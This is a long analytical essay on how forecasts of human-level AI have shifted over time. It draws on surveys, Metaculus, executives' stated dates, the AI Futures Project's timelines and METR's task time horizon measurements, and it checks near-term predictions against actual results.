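If forecasters tended to place human-level AI near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it sooner. A 30-year-old with about 50 years to live would say 45 or 50 years, and a 65-year-old would say 15 or 20. Age and forecast length would have a strong negative correlation, near −1 if everyone followed the pattern closely. AI Impacts calculated a correlation of −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the forecasts.

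Minsky's "within our lifetime" shows that some people think in these terms. But forecasters of any age who say "20 years" usually expect to be alive then, so a list of such dates will seem to fit the law even if no one hopes to live forever. The sample is small and consists mostly of people who wanted to speak publicly about AI, but a strong tendency should still have shown up in it.

### Asking researchers the same question

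Surveys don't depend on which forecasters get quoted. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run a larger survey in several years, with nearly the same questions each time. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew replies from 2,778 researchers. In one version of the main question, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and in another, when they could do so for every *occupation*. Both versions concern what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

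| Survey | Arrival threshold | Even-chance date | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Adult human level | About 2014 | 42 |
| 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040–2050 | About 32 |
| 2016 | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | About 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |

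Michie did not report a median for 1972, so the figure in the table assumes that answers in the 20-to-50-year group were evenly spread. On that assumption, the experts' median date slipped by about 31 years between 1972 and 2013, a slip rate of 0.8. That is close to fusion's long-run rate for power on the grid, though the 1972 and 2013 surveys asked different people about different thresholds.

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a slip rate of −0.2, and then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for AI to do every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same two periods. Most of the 2023 change probably came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the last two surveys. Some of it could have come from AI Impacts widening the survey from two research venues to six.

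In 2023, the date researchers gave for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date they gave for machines being able to do every task. It should have been no later, since occupations are made up of tasks. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought the hardest parts of the work to mind. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the chance of arrival within a set number of years than when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the likelihood that optimists are overrepresented.

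Analysing the surveys adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each set of answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If five researchers give even-chance dates of 2030, 2035, 2050, 2100 and 2200, their median is 2050 and their average is 2083, and neither is obviously the group's opinion. A headline date from one of these surveys is accurate to a decade or two at best. The direction of change between editions is more reliable, provided the analyst treats every edition the same way.

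AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote in October.

### Metaculus

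Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Users can update their forecasts at any time, so the site records changes that happen between surveys. Since 2020 they have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system, which the site defines with unusually specific criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, score well on exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

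The median forecast for human-level AI was roughly 50 years away in 2020 and about six years away by early 2025. The forecast date moved from around 2070 to around 2031, or about eight years earlier for each year that passed (a slip rate of about −8). In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* cited a combined forecast of 2030 from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold.

Nothing like this happened with fusion or the Horizon Report. The American date for a demonstration fusion plant and the Horizon panels' date for adaptive learning each moved earlier once, but both moves soon reversed. The closest match is solar power, where the IEA's implied date for 410 GW had a slip rate of −4. Those forecasters were reacting to panels already installed. AI forecasters were also reacting to results, chiefly language models that did things people had thought were decades off, but they still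 had to guess how far those results were from human level.

### Executives' dates

Company leaders have a reason to give early dates for human-level AI, because investors like early forecasts. Their dates have still slipped less than Musk's dates for self-driving cars.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, AI smarter than any human | 2020: 2025 | 2024: 2025 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |
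| Musk, AI smarter than any human | 2024: 2025 | January 2026: 2026 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, AI surpassing humans | January 2025: 2027 | January 2026: 2027–28 | 0 to 1 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, human-level AI (even chance) | 2011: 2028 | 2023: 2028 | 0 ÷ 12 = 0 |
| Ray Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1999: 2029 | 2024: 2029 | 0 ÷ 25 = 0 |

AI Forecast Ledger, a site that scores public predictions, marks Musk's 2025 date as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). His newer date is harder to score because he never gave a test for "smarter than any human", and AI's abilities vary by task. Todd thinks AI is arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems, yet it still struggles to fold laundry at human speed.

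Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave his date to Kruel in one of the interviews mentioned earlier. Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, gave his in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines that book as one of its five cases. Both dates seemed eccentric for years. By 2023 surveyed researchers had moved their forecasts thirteen years towards them, and by 2025 Metaculus users had come most of the way. Neither date has arrived, so neither man has been proved right, but their forecast dates have come one year closer every year, unlike those for fusion.

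### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, publishes more detail about how its forecasts have changed than anyone else in this field. Two of its members, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and experienced forecaster Eli Lifland, have kept a record of the dates by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching each of three thresholds.

| Milestone | Arrival threshold |
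|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The third is what they now mean by AGI. Their dates for it up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years announced in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

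| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

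Kokotajlo's earliest figures are reconstructed from a forecast he made on Metaculus, and his 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. Between early 2020 and the end of 2022 his date moved 23 years earlier, a slip rate of about −8. Lifland's date also moved earlier, but the shift began later and was more gradual, with a slip rate of about −7 from 2021 to April 2025. In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety tend to favour them. A year later he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

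During 2025 both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's slip rate for the year was about 3.5, and Lifland's was nearly 5 between April and the following January. Lifland gave several reasons, including corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that had made the group famous.

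Newspapers made this slip look larger than it was. *AI 2027* followed a single path in which the breakthroughs come in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year when they published it. Their even-chance dates were later, as happens whenever a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year even though the breakthroughs have an 80% chance of not coming that year. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new even-chance date and reported a delay of about three years. Kokotajlo's even-chance date had moved two years, from 2028 to 2030.

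The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the length of software tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than he had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slight changes, though the group had more ways of estimating the date and felt somewhat more confident.

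### November 2026

On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of three months spent inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

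All the authors now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His date therefore moved at least about a year earlier in three months, a slip rate of about −4 or lower. The authors put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

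They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The range is fairly narrow, but much of it depends on METR's report, and their model had just failed to predict the estimate they were now using to adjust it. They could not say for certain why. They wrote that they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and that there might be errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

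This forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The forecasters want companies and governments to do so, because they think a superhuman researcher with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous. If a pause delays the milestone to 2032, the forecast will remain untested, like the fusion plan of 1976.

Kokotajlo's date is effectively back where it was in January 2025. It slipped by more than three years in 2025 and recovered in 2026, so the slip rate over nearly two years was about 0, although it was never near 0 for long.

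Other people shortened their dates in the same month. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published earlier by Redwood Research, reports that its author raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

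These revisions don't independently confirm one another, because most of the November ones cite METR's report and the forecasters read and interview each other, much as the car executives of 2016 watched the same demonstrations. If METR overestimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI, that error would make many of the forecast dates too early.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had at first endorsed in an explainer. He thinks growth in the computing power available for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. He also objects to the threshold. METR studied how far AI can automate AI research, and the forecasters' model treats the step from there to outperforming top experts in every field as one more research milestone. People who expect a longer wait usually dispute that step, arguing that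 even a superhuman AI researcher would be held up by things outside the laboratory, such as gathering data on other kinds of work. METR's evidence does not address this argument, so it gives people who doubted the step in October no reason to change their minds.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that serious preparation was needed in either case. Erdil's median is now 14 years away, whereas an interview with him and a colleague that Patel published in April 2025 was titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away".

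## Near-term AI forecasts checked against results

Nobody can yet say whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about when AI will outperform every human expert, but many narrower forecasts, such as the best score on a particular test by a particular day, can now be checked. Test scores mostly rose faster than forecast, sometimes reaching the predicted level years early. Company leaders' dates for AI taking over work were mostly too early, and some forecasts overestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow in 2025.

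### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group set up a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on each of four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They gave a probability for every possible score. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

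| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect a system to pass 50% until 2025. The date for passing 50% therefore moved three years earlier in under a year, a slip rate of about −3. AI did worse than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness.

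The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google announced its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. Had Google waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. But the forecast for the following year was also far too low. In 2021 the forecasters had expected 21% by June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

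Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which probably made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50% by 2026.

Steinhardt had been surprised himself, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. He scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well within what he expected. He ranked his own forecasts about level with those on Metaculus and put the Hypermind forecasters last. He was judging a contest he had entered, on only two questions, though he had published his reasoning in advance. The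 exact rules mattered here too, because the contest did not allow calculators, and soon afterwards a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed and then forecast again. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on what happened in AI.

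| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so any single row is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But all four results came in ahead of expectations, and the superforecasters were further off on every one.

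These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. Meng and colleagues had found something similar for the cost of energy technologies. FRI also found no link between accuracy on these questions and people's views on the long-run risks, so the scores don't help much in choosing between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

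FRI has since set up a larger panel that answers new questions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). In the second round, in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the doubters thought AI would first need an entirely new architecture.

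In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof as correct the next day. Many of the doubters had also cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and payment. If FRI waits for the payment, the 2027 forecast will count as correct, because the money cannot arrive before November 2028. But the experts expected AI to take much longer to achieve this than it did.

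### How METR measures the task time horizon

Tests such as MATH stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so many forecasters have moved to the *task time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. The organisation METR publishes the measurements and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

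METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR plots the successes against task length and fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones:

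chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^steepness)

When the task length equals the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1. Its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes, so forecasters have to specify which horizon they mean.

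A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually finish much faster. The AI succeeds about half the time on such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

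The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The fifth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes the figure from The Information's report on METR's November update. That update used a new set of tasks.

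| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

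Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days. Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR's January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, and the November update puts it at about 110 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

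### Objections to the measure

The horizon depends on which tasks METR picks. In January METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% although the model had not changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably measures something slightly different.

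The human times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The paper could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time too.

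Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the easy range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 was probably easier to achieve than it looked, though this cannot explain the growth since.

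The most serious problem is that the models became too capable for the test. If a model solves nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the crossing point depends on a handful of failures. This is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the November update, which added much longer tasks and some without a clear right answer.

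Models did poorly on those open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up since the first "reasoning" models of 2024, but warned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasts of the time horizon therefore apply only to checkable work.

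### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no large jump.

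Greenblatt's next forecast was instead too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR estimated that overall progress at Anthropic was about twice the old rate, with most of the increase due to AI.

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher in case the recent speed-up was real. In early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she wrote that the forecast was much too conservative. In the summer she went back to ten of her other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She thought this prediction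 had clearly failed, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did no better. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

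The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours, so a model would reach it in October 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months.

### Scoring *AI 2027* and other long lists

*AI 2027* made enough dated claims for its authors to grade them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compared each quantity's real progress with its progress in the scenario, so that 100% would mean reality had kept pace. Averaged by category, the scores were 58% to 66%. Averaged over single predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but the group considered this a worse guide. One surprise was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The scenario had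 the score at 85% by the middle of 2025, but actual progress was much slower.

At 65% of the pace, events take about one and a half times as long. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI improving itself from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, the start of that period moves from 21 months after publication to 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), or late 2027, and the end moves from 32 months to 49, or mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

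Nine months later, Mowshowitz judged METR's finding at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. This November grading covered only the speed of AI research, while the February one covered many quantities. Still, applying the 65% figure to that part of the scenario would have produced too slow a forecast.

Most other lists of this kind have mixed scores. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48% if only full hits count. Whether 48% is good depends on how bold the forecasts were, since a writer can raise the figure by predicting likelier outcomes. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. An outside review, *Situational Awareness: a two year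 scorecard* (2026), marks three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade away.

The website AI Digest also ran a public survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. It asked about business as well as test scores, and one participant did worst on business. She expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the starting figure was too low, in which case she was only somewhat too cautious. Revenue is a closer measure of adoption than benchmark scores are, so forecasts of adoption have not always been too optimistic.

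### Company targets and executives' dates

In October 2025, OpenAI set two goals: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and still aimed for the second. By the company's own account, then, a forecast made 11 months ahead came true on time, and the later target date has not yet moved.

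"Intern" is a loose threshold, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had been reached. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published later, in November, estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. It seems fair to call these agents interns, though uneven ones. An automated researcher would have to choose projects well and manage them over weeks or months.

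These figures also suggest how far METR's tasks are from real work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the company's agents succeed just under half the time at two to four hours, a gap of more than ten times. METR had warned of a gap like this because its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work depends on knowing the project.

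Anthropic's safety policy sets a more exact threshold, defining "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before METR's study appeared, the company told prospective investors that it might soon meet this definition. After reading the study, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already had. Outsiders can't check this fully because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

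Predictions about AI replacing workers have done worse. The ones below come from interviews, talks and essays.

| Made | Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google | AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, perhaps 2026 | American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 |
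| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | 17% of organisations had deployed agents by April 2026, in Gartner's figures |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | An AI that works as a mid-level engineer | 2025 | By the end of the year the best public model managed five-hour software tasks half the time |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About right for many teams at Anthropic; about half of new code at Google at the end of 2025 |
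| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Not true of most companies |
| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Too early to score |

The accuracy of Amodei's first date for AI-written code depends on whose code is counted. He later said he had been right about Anthropic and some of its customers, but most people who heard him in March had presumably thought he meant everyone. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his date was perhaps a year too early for them and too early by an unknown amount for everyone else.

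His forecast about jobs has until 2030 to come true. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Companies have also announced AI replacements for staff that did not last. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. By May 2025 its chief executive had admitted that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna was recruiting people again. The chatbot could handle most conversations, but customers still wanted a person for the rest. Waymo keeps remote helpers for much the same reason.

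### One measure of capability and one of adoption

OpenAI's success rate on half-day research tasks doubled in seven months. Over roughly the same period, output per hour across American business grew at an ordinary pace. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. A forecast that the gains on research tasks would quickly speed up productivity growth would have been premature.

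Cost is part of the reason. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Few employers would spend that much on AI for one employee. When FRI asked experts about ordinary workplaces in 2025, they expected AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours by 2030.

The national figure can also easily miss gains in a single occupation. Software developers earn something like 2% of American wages, so if AI raised their output per hour by 20% in a year, national productivity would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Productivity growth often moves by more than that from one quarter to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. A weak figure is therefore consistent with AI helping the people who use it most, but not with the economy-wide change that some executives had predicted for 2025.

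## What the cases share and where they differ

Forecasters kept moving the expected date for fusion power later and the date for solar power earlier. They have moved the date for human-level AI in both directions. The table compares the main series of forecasts, with each row using a single threshold for arrival where the forecasts allow it.

| Technology | Source of the forecasts | Arrival threshold | Slip rate | Measured progress | Status in December 2026 |
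|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in university teaching | Horizon Report panels | About 20% of institutions | 1 (2005–2014) | Research papers up 255% from 2011 to 2018 | A niche tool |
| Speech recognition | Gartner | 20% to 30% of the target audience | At least 0.74 (1995–2014) | None published with the forecasts | In everyday use |
| Quantum computing | Gartner | 20% to 30% of the target audience | Unknown, because the band is open-ended | Failure rate down to 1 in 200,000 on one machine | In use for experiments |
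| Fusion power | US government programme | Demonstration plant | 1.7 (1974–1990) | Gain up 10,000-fold in the 15 years to 1990 | Not built |
| Laser ignition | NIF's builders | Fuel that heats itself faster than it cools | 0.67 (2004–2022) | Gain of about 4 by 2025 | Reached in 2022 |
| Self-driving cars | Elon Musk | A Tesla that needs nobody's attention | 0.9 (2015–2026) | A million taxi miles without a monitor by September 2026 | A small number of taxis |
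| Solar power | IEA | 410 GW worldwide | −4 (2010–2012) | Yearly additions up from about 15 GW in 2010 to 605 GW in 2025 | Passed in 2018 |
| Human-level AI, earlier surveys | AI researchers | Adult human level, then most professions | 0.8 (1972–2013) | None that forecasters agreed on | Not reached |
| Human-level AI, recent surveys | AI researchers | Every task | −2 (2016–2023) | Task time horizon up from 3.5 minutes in 2023 to about a working week in 2026 | Not reached |

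Only three of these technologies stayed the same number of years away or moved further off: games in teaching, fusion power and, very nearly, Musk's self-driving Teslas. Speech recognition and laser ignition also ran years late, but the wait for them shrank until they arrived. Researchers have several general explanations for forecasts like these, and each fits some cases much better than others.

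### The planning fallacy

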